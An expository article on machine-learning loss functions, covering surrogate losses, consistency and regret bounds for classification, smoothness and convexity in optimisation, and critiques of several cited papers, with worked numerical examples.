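# Loss functions: stating a task's goal in a form an optimiser can use

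## What a loss function states and what an optimiser needs

A loss function is a rule that turns a prediction and the correct answer into a single number, larger for a worse prediction. People use this number to compare models, and during training a program called an optimiser adjusts the model to lower the number's average over a set of examples. The idea goes back to Laplace, and Abraham Wald reintroduced it in statistics in the middle of the twentieth century. Apart from choosing the data and the form of the model, choosing a loss function is the designer's most direct way to specify what counts as a good prediction.

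### Model, loss and risk

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters $w$. It takes an input $x$, say the words of a document or this morning's air pressure, and returns a prediction $\hat{y} = f(x; w)$. The target value $y$ is the answer that somebody recorded for that input, and the loss $\ell(y, \hat{y})$ compares the two. Averaging the loss over the $n$ examples of a training set gives the empirical risk:

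$$R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, f(x_i; w))$$

The expected risk, $R(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x; w))]$, is the same average over every input and answer the model could meet. Designers want a low expected risk but can compute only the empirical risk, and the difference between the two can be large. *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) gives the extreme case of a look-up table that returns the stored answer for each training input and a fixed default for everything else. The table has the lowest possible empirical risk but is useless on new inputs. Designers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure the loss on those too.

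The gradient $\nabla R_n(w)$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the risk rises as that parameter grows. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla R_n(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. No other direction lowers the risk faster, but this holds only very close to $w$.

Scardapane defines a loss as a scalar, differentiable function for which a lower value means a better prediction. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) leaves differentiability out of the definition and lists it among the properties that a loss may or may not have. The difference matters because a measure of what the designer wants may not have a slope that an optimiser can use. Scardapane notes an "inherent tension" between encoding a notion of performance and being useful for numerical optimisation.

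The *target loss* is the measure of error the designer wants to reduce, whether or not any method can optimise it directly. The *training loss* is the function the optimiser lowers. When the two differ, the training loss is called a *surrogate*.

### Which prediction is better, and by how much

Scardapane's definition only ranks predictions as better or worse. A loss also measures how much better one prediction is than another, which matters because training averages losses over many examples.

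On a single example, absolute error $|y - \hat{y}|$ and squared error $(y - \hat{y})^2$ rank all predictions identically, because both shrink as the prediction gets nearer the true value. They can disagree when averaged over several examples. Suppose model A makes errors of 0 and 10 on two examples, while model B makes errors of 6 and 6. A has the lower mean absolute error (5 against 6), but B has the lower mean squared error (36 against 50). The two losses weigh one large error differently against several middling ones, and the right weighting depends on the task. Mean absolute error suits a shop that loses a fixed sum on every unit it misjudges, but probably not drug dosing, where an error of 10 may do far more than ten times the harm of an error of 1.

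The choice between squared and absolute error also determines what a model predicts when the answer is uncertain. Suppose identical inputs led to the answers 0, 0 and 9. A model that must give one number for all three minimises squared error by predicting 3, the mean, and absolute error by predicting 0, the median. Designers who want something in between often use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With the switch at an error of 1, the Huber loss is 4.75 for A and 5.5 for B, so it ranks A ahead of B, as absolute error does.

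### A loss as a statement about noise

A more principled way to decide how much each error counts is to specify how the errors arise. Let the model's output define a probability distribution over answers, $p(y \mid f(x))$. If the examples are independent, the probability that the model gives to the whole data set, called its likelihood, is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Maximising this product is the same as minimising the sum of the negative logarithms, so $-\log p(y \mid f(x))$ serves as the loss for each example.

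Squared error follows from one particular assumption. Suppose that each answer equals the model's output plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$p(y \mid f(x)) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

and the negative logarithm is

$$-\log p(y \mid f(x)) = \log\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{(y - f(x))^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The first two terms do not depend on the model's output, and the factor $1/2\sigma^2$ rescales the third without moving its minimum, so minimising the sum is the same as minimising the squared error. If the noise differs from one example to the next, the factor must stay, and it gives less weight to examples with noisier answers.

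Comparing models A and B shows how strong the Gaussian assumption is. With $\sigma = 1$, the Gaussian likelihoods of their errors are proportional to $e^{-50}$ and $e^{-36}$, so B's errors are over a million times as probable as A's. A Laplace distribution, whose density falls as $e^{-|y - f(x)|}$, makes large errors less improbable, and its negative logarithm gives absolute error. Under it, the likelihoods are proportional to $e^{-10}$ and $e^{-12}$, so A's errors are about seven times as probable as B's. On this reading, someone who trains on squared error by habit has assumed that large errors hardly ever happen. The reading also applies to models that output a whole distribution. Their negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when a forecaster states its true belief.

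Scardapane's further claim that all losses used in practice come from this principle seems too strong. The hinge loss, $\ell = \max(0, 1 - y\hat{y})$ for labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, is common in practice and appears in his own book. If it were a negative log probability, $e^{-\ell}$ would be the probability of each label, and the two probabilities would add up to 1 for every model score $\hat{y}$. They add up to about 0.74 when the score is 0 and about 1.14 when it is 1. The hinge loss as it stands is therefore not the negative logarithm of any distribution over labels, and it needs a different justification.

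### What gradient methods need

Gradient descent makes no progress without a slope where the model is wrong, however well the loss states the goal. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2017) studied a network whose output is rounded down to the nearest of a list of known levels, and wrote that training it directly is "doomed to fail". If the levels are whole numbers and the correct answer is 5, a raw output of 3.4 gives a prediction of 3. Raising the raw output to 3.5 changes neither the prediction nor the error. The derivative with respect to every parameter is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. A loss like this, with zero gradient almost everywhere, is called *flat*. The number of misclassified items is flat for the same reason.

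Large-scale training also depends on the risk being an average over examples. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a small random batch gives an estimate that is right on average. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give the example of a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. A method that reads all the data at every step does ten times as much work as on the smaller set to take the same step, while one that samples examples does no extra work. In the well-behaved case they analyse, the work needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ is proportional to $n \log(1/\epsilon)$ for the full-data method, where $n$ is the number of examples, and to $1/\epsilon$ for the sampling method, whatever the value of $n$.

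Some measures of quality, such as precision, are not averages of this kind. Precision is the number of correctly flagged items divided by the total number flagged. Suppose one batch has 1 flagged item, which is correct, and another has 9, of which 3 are correct. The batch precisions average 0.67, but precision over both batches is 0.4. Averaging over sampled batches therefore gives the wrong answer here, whether or not precision has slopes an optimiser can use.

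A gradient estimate that is right on average may still vary too much to be useful. Bottou and colleagues assume that the variance of the estimate stays below a constant $M$ plus a multiple of the squared length of the true gradient. Even then, with a fixed step size, they guarantee only that the risk falls to within some distance of its minimum, and this distance is proportional to both $M$ and the step size. Halving the step size halves the distance but takes about twice as many steps. A training loss with very noisy gradients can therefore be correct in principle but require too much computation to be practical.

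A loss must also be quick to compute, because training evaluates it at every step. One that needs a person to read each output is too slow. Some methods, such as genetic algorithms, work without derivatives, but Ciampiconi and colleagues warn that they may scale poorly to many parameters. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest had about 60 million parameters, so finding its gradient by nudging one parameter at a time would take some 60 million evaluations for a single step. Back-propagation applies the chain rule backwards through the network and computes all the slopes in one pass, provided that each operation has a slope.

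### What convexity and smoothness add

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent with suitable step sizes cannot get stuck in a worse local minimum. Squared error is convex in the prediction. It is also convex in the parameters of a linear model, but generally not in those of a neural network. For non-convex functions, theory guarantees only a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Trained neural networks still perform well in practice, but convexity does not explain why.

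The smoothness of a function affects how large a step an optimiser can safely take. A function $F$ is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a constant $L$ times the distance moved. A full-gradient step of size $\eta$ then lowers $F$ by at least $\eta(1 - \eta L/2)\lVert\nabla F\rVert^2$, so any step size below $2/L$ makes progress. For example, $F(w) = w^2$ has $L = 2$, and each step multiplies $w$ by $1 - 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.5$ the first step reaches the minimum, with $\eta = 1$ the parameter alternates between $w$ and $-w$, and with any larger $\eta$ it diverges. If no single $L$ holds everywhere, shrinking the steps towards zero does not always prevent divergence. *Gradient Descent in the Absence of Global Lipschitz Continuity of the Gradients* (2022) constructs a differentiable function on which the objective values diverge despite such shrinking steps.

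### Kinks and jumps

Absolute error is not smooth. It has a kink at zero error, where its slope switches from $-1$ to $+1$ and it has no derivative. Mathematicians use a *subgradient* there instead, which is any slope $g$ for which the line through the point with that slope stays on or below the function. At the kink, every $g$ from $-1$ to $1$ qualifies. Scardapane notes that, in practice, an optimiser that starts from a random point will never hit the kink exactly. *Perturbed Iterate SGD for Lipschitz Continuous Loss Functions* (2020) supports this for losses whose rate of change is bounded, since their gradient exists almost everywhere and sampling estimates it without bias.

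A kink can do harm when it is at the minimum itself, and *GD doesn't make the cut* (2024) stresses that gradient methods struggle there. The slope of $|w|$, for example, does not shrink as $w$ approaches the minimum. With a starting point of $w = 1$ and a fixed step size of 0.3, gradient descent moves to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, then alternates between $-0.2$ and 0.1 forever. Reducing the step size over time fixes this, since the steps still point towards the minimum and the kink disrupts only the last stretch of training.

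A loss needs to be more than differentiable almost everywhere. The rounding function above satisfies that condition. *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018) observes that functions met in practice are "virtually always" continuously differentiable outside a negligible set, so the condition excludes very few of them.

Adding up a function's slopes gives its total change across a kink, but not across a jump. Between $w = -1$ and $w = 2$, $|w|$ has a slope of $-1$ over a length of 1, then $+1$ over a length of 2. These add up to $+1$, which is the change from $|-1|$ to $|2|$. Across a step from 0 to 1, the slopes add up to 0 although the function rises by 1, because the whole change happens at the jump, where the function has no slope. *Distribution Theoretic Semantics for Non-Smooth Differentiable Programming* (2022) uses a wider notion of derivative in which each jump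 contributes an infinitely narrow spike, scaled to the size of the jump. A method that samples ordinary slopes at scattered points misses all of these spikes.

The usual remedy is to spread the spike out. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) considers a gate that outputs one value when $x$ lies between two bounds and another value otherwise. One can replace each comparison with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, or add random noise to $x$ and average the output. Both methods give the function a slope near the bounds. The curve must be wide to have a noticeable slope far from the bounds, but the wider it is, the less closely it matches the original function.

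### Two gaps

That trade opens a gap between the target loss and the training loss. There is another gap before it, between what the designer is after and the target loss itself. (Both are separate from the difference between training data and new data, which exists even when the loss is perfect.)

A program that advises travellers when to leave for the airport should help them catch their flights without wasting the morning. If its designer chooses as the target loss the mean absolute error, in minutes, between the traveller's arrival and the closing of the gate, then arriving ten minutes late counts the same as arriving ten minutes early, even though the late traveller misses the flight. Even a perfect optimiser would reproduce this mistake. The designer could instead set a penalty of 1 point for each minute of waiting and 500 for a missed flight. This target is much closer to the goal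 but harder to optimise, because it jumps when the gate closes and is flat for every later arrival, where the advice is worst. The optimiser therefore needs a surrogate, perhaps one that replaces the jump with a steep ramp.

To see how much a surrogate hurts performance, a designer can train models on several candidates and compare their target loss on held-out examples. Bottou and colleagues say that the choice of loss is "usually guided by experimentation". This comparison can't reveal a bad target loss, because it judges the models by that loss. In the airport case, the evidence would have to come from travellers who missed their flights.

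## Sorting items into two classes: the error count and its substitutes

Theorists understand surrogates best in the simplest kind of prediction, sorting items into two classes. A mail filter separates spam from other mail, and a medical test separates infected samples from clean ones. Often the designer only wants as few mistakes as possible. But the number of mistakes is a flat loss, so the designer has to train on a surrogate instead. Mathematicians have worked out when this is safe and how much it can reduce accuracy.

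### The margin and three losses

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a positive item and $-1$ for a negative one. The model gives each item a score $f(x)$, which can be any real number, and predicts the class with the same sign. The *margin* is the product $m = y f(x)$. It is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one, and its size is the distance of the score from zero, where the prediction switches. Three common losses depend on the margin alone:

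$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}(m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \le 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } m > 0 \end{cases} \qquad \ell_{\text{hinge}}(m) = \max(0,\, 1 - m) \qquad \ell_{\text{logistic}}(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$$

The goal here is to minimise the error rate, which is the average of the 0-1 loss. The hinge loss is the training loss of the support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s. The logistic loss is a negative log-likelihood. With more than two classes, it becomes cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural network classifiers. The table gives the three losses for a positive item at four scores, with slopes in brackets.

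| Score | 0-1 loss | Hinge loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 (0) | 6 (−1) | 5.007 (−0.993) |
| −0.5 | 1 (0) | 1.5 (−1) | 0.974 (−0.622) |
| 0.5 | 0 (0) | 0.5 (−1) | 0.474 (−0.378) |
| 2 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0.127 (−0.119) |

At a score of −0.5 the model is wrong, but only the hinge and logistic losses have a slope there. Both fall as the score rises, even after the prediction becomes correct, the hinge loss until the margin reaches 1 and the logistic loss indefinitely. Both are also several times larger at −5 than at −0.5, although an item at either score counts as one mistake. A single item with an extreme score can therefore outweigh many others, which matters when the model is very simple.

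### Why designers do not minimise the count directly

If each item comes with a single number, such as a blood reading, a designer can sort the items by that number and try every cut-off to find a good classifier, without using gradient descent. A thousand items with distinct readings allow only 2,000 different sets of predictions, counting both directions of the cut. With ten numbers per item and a linear model, a thousand items generally allow more than $10^{23}$.

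Cleverer searches than trying every possibility exist, but they run into the same wall. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, call minimising the error count computationally intractable for many nontrivial classes of functions, and point to a 1997 paper by Arora and colleagues. They add that the 0-1 loss is not convex in the margin, which suggests where the difficulty comes from but does not prove it. (Linear models do have an easy case. If one of them makes no mistakes at all on the training set, linear programming finds it quickly.)

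For models that are linear in their parameters, a convex function of the margin avoids the difficulty because the average loss is also convex in the parameters. For neural networks, the average loss is generally not convex in the parameters, so the function only provides a usable slope.

Surrogates also help choose among the many ways a flexible model can often reach zero training errors. The error count is the same for all of them, but the hinge loss is lower for those that keep every item well away from the boundary. Bartlett and colleagues describe this as a regularising effect. For some very rich classes of models, theorists can bound the error on new items after training on a surrogate, but no such uniform bound is possible after minimising the error count.

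### When a surrogate is consistent

Suppose that a share $\eta$ of the items with some particular input are positive. To make the fewest mistakes on them, a model should predict positive if $\eta$ is above one half and negative if it is below. A surrogate $\varphi$, applied to the margin, gives these items an average loss that depends on their common score $s$:

$$C_\eta(s) = \eta\,\varphi(s) + (1 - \eta)\,\varphi(-s)$$

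The surrogate is safe if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, no score with the wrong sign can bring $C_\eta$ to its lowest value. Bartlett and colleagues call such a loss classification-calibrated. It is also a *consistent surrogate*, meaning that driving the surrogate risk towards its minimum over all possible functions drives the error rate towards its minimum too. Calibration here does not mean that stated probabilities match observed frequencies.

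With $\eta = 0.7$, the average hinge loss has its minimum of 0.6 at a score of 1, and it is at least 1 for any score of zero or below. The average logistic loss has its minimum of 0.611 at a score of 0.847, and it is at least 0.693 for any score of zero or below. Both losses pass for this and every other value of $\eta$.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) restates a much quicker test for convex losses. A convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a derivative at a margin of zero and this derivative is negative. The loss $\max(0, -m)$, which comes from an early learning machine called the perceptron, fails the test because it has a kink at zero. A model that scores every item 0 gets a perceptron loss of 0, the lowest possible, without learning anything about which class is more common. The hinge loss is the same function with its kink moved to a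 margin of 1, which makes it consistent.

Models trained on different consistent surrogates can still learn different things. The best score under the logistic loss is $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, so a designer can recover the probability from the score, as expected of a proper scoring rule. The best score under the hinge loss is 1 for every $\eta$ strictly between one half and 1. A model trained on it learns which class is more common for a given input but not by how much, which is enough for someone who only wants few mistakes.

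### From surrogate regret to error regret

Consistency describes what happens when the surrogate risk reaches its minimum, but real training stops short of it. *Regret* measures the shortfall: it is the difference between a model's risk and the lowest risk that any function could attain. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the two regrets obey

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

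where $R$ is the error rate, $R_\varphi$ is the surrogate risk, and stars mark the lowest attainable values. For a convex consistent surrogate the function $\psi$ is

$$\psi(\theta) = \varphi(0) - \min_s C_{(1+\theta)/2}(s)$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the difference between the two classes' shares among some inputs, so the shares are $(1+\theta)/2$ and $(1-\theta)/2$. Predicting the rarer class adds $\theta$ to the error rate on these inputs. The smallest surrogate regret at which a model can make this mistake is $\psi(\theta)$. If $\psi(\theta)$ is large, a low surrogate regret rules the mistake out.

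For the hinge loss, $\psi(\theta) = \theta$. For the logistic loss, $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta^2/2$ and very close to it when $\theta$ is small. A hinge regret of 0.0002 therefore guarantees an error regret of at most 0.0002, while the same logistic regret guarantees only an error regret of at most $\sqrt{2 \times 0.0002} = 0.02$, a hundred times as much.

The hundredfold difference can occur, because a model can reach the limit. Suppose all items look alike, 51% of them are positive, and a model scores them all just below zero. It is wrong on 51% of them, whereas always predicting positive would be wrong on 49%, so its error regret is 0.02. Its logistic loss is almost exactly 0.6931 and the best attainable is 0.6929, so its logistic regret is about 0.0002. Its hinge loss is 1 and the best attainable is 0.98, so its hinge regret is 0.02, the same as its error regret. Bartlett and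 colleagues proved that no better bound of this form holds for all data.

The example also suggests that the difference matters less when few items are nearly a coin toss, as in many tasks. For data in which $\eta$ stays at least some fixed distance from one half, Frank gives a bound that is linear even for the logistic loss. If the more likely label has probability at least 70% for every input, the error regret is at most about 12 times the logistic regret, so a logistic regret of 0.0002 guarantees an error regret of at most about 0.0024. If the input determines the label, the factor is about 1.4 and the bound is about 0.0003. Curvature can even help on such data. Bartlett and colleagues found that when few items are near a coin toss, strictly convex losses let the risk fall faster as the training set grows than standard arguments would suggest.

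Some losses also take more optimisation steps than others to reach the same surrogate regret. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, compare the convergence guarantees for convex problems, in which the surrogate regret after $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ for a smooth loss and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for one with kinks. If both constants were 1, the logistic regret after 10,000 steps would be 0.0001 and the hinge regret 0.01. These guarantee error regrets of at most about 0.014 and 0.01 respectively. The two guarantees are close because the logistic loss converges faster, but its error bound depends on the square root of its surrogate regret. A smooth loss with a linear regret bound would guarantee 0.0001.

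### Whether smoothness costs accuracy

For about a decade, the evidence suggested that no convex loss could combine the two. In 2014 Mahdavi and colleagues studied losses between the hinge and the logistic and found that smoother ones had worse regret bounds. In 2021 Frongillo and Waggoner proved that losses with a certain kind of curvature cannot have a bound better than a square root, while consistent losses made of straight pieces have linear bounds. In *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024), Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved that the rate for smooth losses is exactly a square root, and extended the result to cross-entropy and other common losses for many classes.

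Their theorem for two classes requires a convex loss with a continuous second derivative, a non-zero slope at a margin of zero, and positive curvature there. A short calculation shows what the curvature does. Near zero, a smooth loss is approximately $\varphi(0) + \varphi'(0)m + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi''(0)m^2$. With shares of $(1+\theta)/2$ and $(1-\theta)/2$, the average loss at score $s$ is then

$$C(s) \approx \varphi(0) + \theta\,\varphi'(0)\,s + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi''(0)\,s^2$$

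and its minimum lies below $\varphi(0)$ by

$$\psi(\theta) \approx \frac{\varphi'(0)^2}{2\,\varphi''(0)}\,\theta^2$$

For the logistic loss, $\varphi'(0) = -\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\varphi''(0) = \tfrac{1}{4}$, which gives $\theta^2/2$ again. When the classes are almost balanced, the curvature keeps the best score near zero. If 51% of items are positive, the best score is only 0.04, and a score slightly on the wrong side of zero adds very little to the expected loss. If $\varphi''(0)$ were zero, the formula would fail, because nothing would keep the best score near zero.

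*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses* (Cao, Bao and colleagues, 2025) proves that the supposed trade-off can be avoided. For any target loss with finitely many labels and predictions, it constructs a convex, smooth surrogate and a rule for turning scores into predictions, and the pair has a linear regret bound. The construction adds a piecewise linear function derived from the target loss to a smooth, strongly convex function of the class probabilities, such as negative Shannon entropy. A standard method then turns the sum into a loss. The strongly convex function makes the loss smooth, and the piecewise linear function keeps the regret bound linear. The designer can still recover the class probabilities from the scores.

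Mohri and Zhong object that with more than two classes this surrogate has no explicit formula, so each gradient step requires solving a small optimisation problem of its own. Their alternative can be written down directly. It takes an increasing convex function $\Phi$, such as $\Phi(u) = \log(1 + e^u)$, and joins its two outer parts with a straight line:

$$\bar{\Phi}(m) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi(-1-m)}{\Phi'(0)} + 2 & \text{if } m < -1 \\[2ex] 1 - m + \dfrac{\Phi(0)}{\Phi'(0)} & \text{if } -1 \le m \le 1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi(1-m)}{\Phi'(0)} & \text{if } m > 1 \end{cases}$$

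Dividing by $\Phi'(0)$ gives the curved parts a slope of $-1$ where they meet the line, so the whole function has a continuous slope. On the line there is no curvature, and the theorem of Mao and colleagues does not apply. For the 51% example, with the logistic function as $\Phi$, the best score is 1.04. If only 49% were positive it would be $-1.04$. The best score thus jumps across the middle when the majority changes, and a model that scores these items just below zero has a regret of about 0.02, as it had under the hinge loss. (The introduction of the 2026 paper blames vanishing curvature for the square-root rate. Its later discussion and the calculation above agree that the cause is positive curvature.)

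A rounded hinge loss is a simple example. It equals $1 - m$ for margins up to 0.5, $(1.5 - m)^2/2$ from there to 1.5, and 0 beyond. The pieces match in value and slope where they meet, so the loss is convex and smooth. Setting $s = 0.5$ in the average loss gives $1 - \theta/2$, so $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta/2$, and the error regret is at most twice the surrogate regret. Mohri and Zhong warn that rounding the hinge loss generally brings back the square root. That happens when the rounded stretch reaches a margin of 0, but here it starts at 0.5. The rounded hinge is a one-sided member of their own family, with a straight stretch that ends at 0.5 instead of 1.

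If the straight stretch runs from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the error regret is at most the surrogate regret divided by $\tau$, so a shorter stretch gives a weaker bound. With $\tau = 0.00001$, a surrogate regret of 0.0002 gives a bound of 20, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Tests on data

Mohri and Zhong first checked the rates on a biased coin that lands on one side with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \delta$, for values of $\delta$ from 0.0001 to 0.1. They computed both regrets exactly, without training a model. The error regret was proportional to the surrogate regret for the linear-core losses and to its square root for the logistic loss. When they shrank the straight stretch to $\tau = 0.00001$, the linear-core curve coincided with the logistic one. This confirms the algebra but doesn't measure how often the two classes are almost equally likely in real data.

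An older comparison gives some reason to doubt that regret rates matter much in practice. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy in Classification Tasks*, trained standard networks with squared error and with cross-entropy. Squared error did as well or better on most of the language and speech tasks, while cross-entropy did slightly better on images. In its two-class form, $(1-m)^2$, squared error is consistent and has $\psi(\theta) = \theta^2$, which gives a square-root rate like that of the logistic loss. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer either loss, and the differences between tasks must have another cause.

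The newer test by Mohri and Zhong compares cross-entropy with a loss that has a better rate. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave some of the training images wrong labels. Ambiguous images were more likely to be mislabelled, much as a person might mistake a wolf for a dog. They trained a ResNet-18, a common network design, for 50 passes over the data with each of three losses: cross-entropy, a variant called generalised cross-entropy that they tuned for each noise level, and a linear-core loss. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

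| Noise level | Cross-entropy | Generalised cross-entropy | Linear-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.20 | 83.23 | 84.24 |
| 30% | 77.83 | 77.90 | 80.52 |
| 40% | 72.88 | 72.93 | 75.49 |
| 50% | 61.08 | 61.14 | 63.57 |
| 60% | 37.50 | 37.57 | 39.86 |

The linear-core loss does best at every noise level, beating cross-entropy by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The paper attributes this to the loss's constant slope. The version used here has a slope of $-1$ for every margin below 1, so bending the network's boundary around the items that are most wrong brings no extra reduction in loss. In a check at 40% noise, the slopes on wrongly labelled images ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0 in size under cross-entropy and clustered at 1.0 under the linear-core loss.

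This shows that the slopes differ, but not that the difference produced the better accuracy. The linear-core loss also sums separate comparisons between the correct class and each of the other nine, which cross-entropy does not, and this alone could change the result. The table leaves out a hinge loss in the same summed form, which would have been a useful control because it has the same constant slope without the smoothness. It also gives no error bars or results for clean labels. The experiment is decent evidence that this loss helps with ambiguous mislabelled images, but weak evidence that its regret rate is the reason.

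Smoothness did help optimisation directly. With a fixed step size, training on the hinge loss stalled as the parameters jumped back and forth around the minimum, while training on a linear-core loss settled to high precision. The gain in speed was larger in tagging, where a model labels every word of a sentence and the computation in standard methods grows with the square of the number of possible tags. Mohri and Zhong instead estimate the gradient from a few sampled sequences of tags. On English text with an artificially enlarged set of 4,000 tags, their model reached 83% accuracy in 4.5 seconds, against 78.4 seconds for a standard method on the same network. This speed comes from the sampling and is weak evidence about accuracy in the two-class problem.

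### When the model is too simple

Minimising a consistent surrogate over all possible functions leads to the lowest error rate, but a designer always searches a smaller set. Within that set, minimising the surrogate can lead to a very bad choice.

Take the model $f(x) = wx$, which has a single parameter. The training set has nine positive items at $x = 1$ and one negative item at $x = 20$. Any positive $w$ gives all ten items positive scores and gets one of them wrong. The total hinge loss is

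$$9\max(0,\, 1 - w) + \max(0,\, 1 + 20w)$$

and its minimum is at $w = -0.05$. This gives the nine positive items a score of $-0.05$ and the negative item a score of $-1$, so the model with the lowest hinge loss gets nine out of ten wrong. The negative item wins because its score changes twenty times as fast with $w$ as each of the others.

Switching to another convex consistent surrogate does not help. At $w = 0$, the slope of the total loss is $9\varphi'(0) - 20\varphi'(0) = -11\varphi'(0)$. Every such surrogate has a negative $\varphi'(0)$, so this slope is positive. Because the total loss is convex, it can then reach its minimum only at a negative $w$. The logistic loss, with its minimum near $w = -0.06$, fails here as the hinge loss does, and so do the linear-core losses.

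Adding a constant to the model removes the failure. With $f(x) = wx + b$, the line can pass through 1 at $x = 1$ and $-1$ at $x = 20$. All ten margins are then 1, so the hinge loss is zero and there are no mistakes. The argument for consistency assumes that the best score can be chosen for each input separately. The model $wx$ doesn't allow this, because its scores at $x = 1$ and $x = 20$ always have the same sign. A richer model, such as $wx + b$, allows the two scores to be set independently, so the argument holds again.

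Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, accounts for the limits of the model by deriving bounds that compare it with the best one in the same class, for linear models and for networks with one hidden layer. These bounds include an extra term, which Mao and colleagues identify as the main difference between smooth surrogates once the rates are equal. The term is the lowest average loss in the class minus the average loss if the best model in the class could be picked separately for each input. For the hinge loss in the example it is 0.945, because one value of $w$ must serve both inputs, while separate values could bring the loss to zero. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 0.945, so it holds but does not rule out the actual error rate of 0.9. Adding the constant reduces the term to zero.

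How much this matters for current practice is debatable. Cao and colleagues analyse all possible functions, which they consider reasonable because modern networks have enough parameters to be very flexible. That seems right for a large network, though nobody has shown it in general. The danger is more serious for small models. Zhong cites experiments by Long and Servedio (2013) in which losses that are consistent within the model class, but not over all functions, did much better than a loss with the usual guarantee. A designer can at least notice the failure easily by also counting training errors. The one-parameter model has an unremarkable hinge loss of 0.945 but misclassifies nine out of ten training items.

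### When the target changes

A surrogate is consistent only with respect to a particular target loss, and it may stop being consistent if the target changes slightly. Suppose an opponent may move each input by up to a distance $\epsilon$, and an item counts as an error if any such move leads to a wrong prediction. Designers usually train for this target by minimising the largest value a surrogate takes within that distance. Frank reports that no convex surrogate is consistent for this target on all data.

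The counterexample has positive and negative items spread in the same way over a ball of radius $\epsilon$. A model gives the centre a tiny negative score and every other point a tiny positive one. As the scores shrink towards zero, the surrogate risk approaches its minimum. But the opponent can move every positive item to the centre, and the model already misclassifies the negative items, so it gets every item wrong. Predicting positive everywhere would misclassify only half of them. Frank considers such data atypical, and convex losses remain consistent when the data have a density and the best classifier is essentially unique. Some non-convex losses avoid the problem, including a hinge loss that stops growing at 1.

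(Ranking, the subject of a later section, has impossibility results of its own.)

Surrogates can also fail unnoticed in methods that people already use. Some researchers judge how well a trained model will perform on new, unlabelled data by training a second model, a critic, to agree with it on familiar data and disagree with it on the new data. The aim is to maximise the critic's rate of disagreement on the new data minus its rate on the familiar data. Both rates are averages of a 0-1 loss, so training needs surrogates. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that two published surrogates, one by Rosenfeld and Garg and the other by Ginsberg and colleagues, are inconsistent when there are more than two classes.

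The surrogate of Ginsberg and colleagues can make the critic agree with the model where it should disagree. Suppose there are five classes and an input is half as common in the familiar data as in the new data. The critic should disagree with the model on this input, because it gains 1 on the new data for every 0.5 it loses on the familiar data. The surrogate combines two penalties. The first penalises disagreement on the familiar data, and the second, applied to the new data, is lowest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over the other four classes. For this input, the surrogate is lowest when the critic gives the model's class a probability of 1/3 and each of the others 1/6. The model's class is still the critic's top choice, so the critic agrees with the model.

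Marchant and colleagues replace the second penalty with $-\log(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the critic gives to the model's class, and they state that the resulting surrogate is consistent for any number of classes. The same input casts doubt on this. The new surrogate depends only on $p$ and is again lowest at $p = 1/3$. A critic can reach this minimum by putting the remaining 2/3 on one other class, in which case it disagrees with the model, or by spreading it evenly, in which case it still agrees. The replacement therefore no longer pushes the critic towards the wrong answer, but still allows it.

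Removing that pressure appears to help in practice. Marchant and colleagues compared their surrogate with that of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of models and data shifts from 11 image benchmarks, and theirs found the larger disagreement in almost 80%. The true maximum is unknown, so the comparison shows only which surrogate came closer to it. They also used critics to detect harmful changes in heart disease records with five levels of severity, repeating each test 500 times. With 10 new records, the area under the detection curve (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) was 0.821 with the surrogate of Ginsberg and colleagues and 0.908 with the new one. With 50 records, both were nearly perfect, at 0.995 and 1.000.

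## Weather forecasting: squared error, blurred forecasts and scores for ensembles

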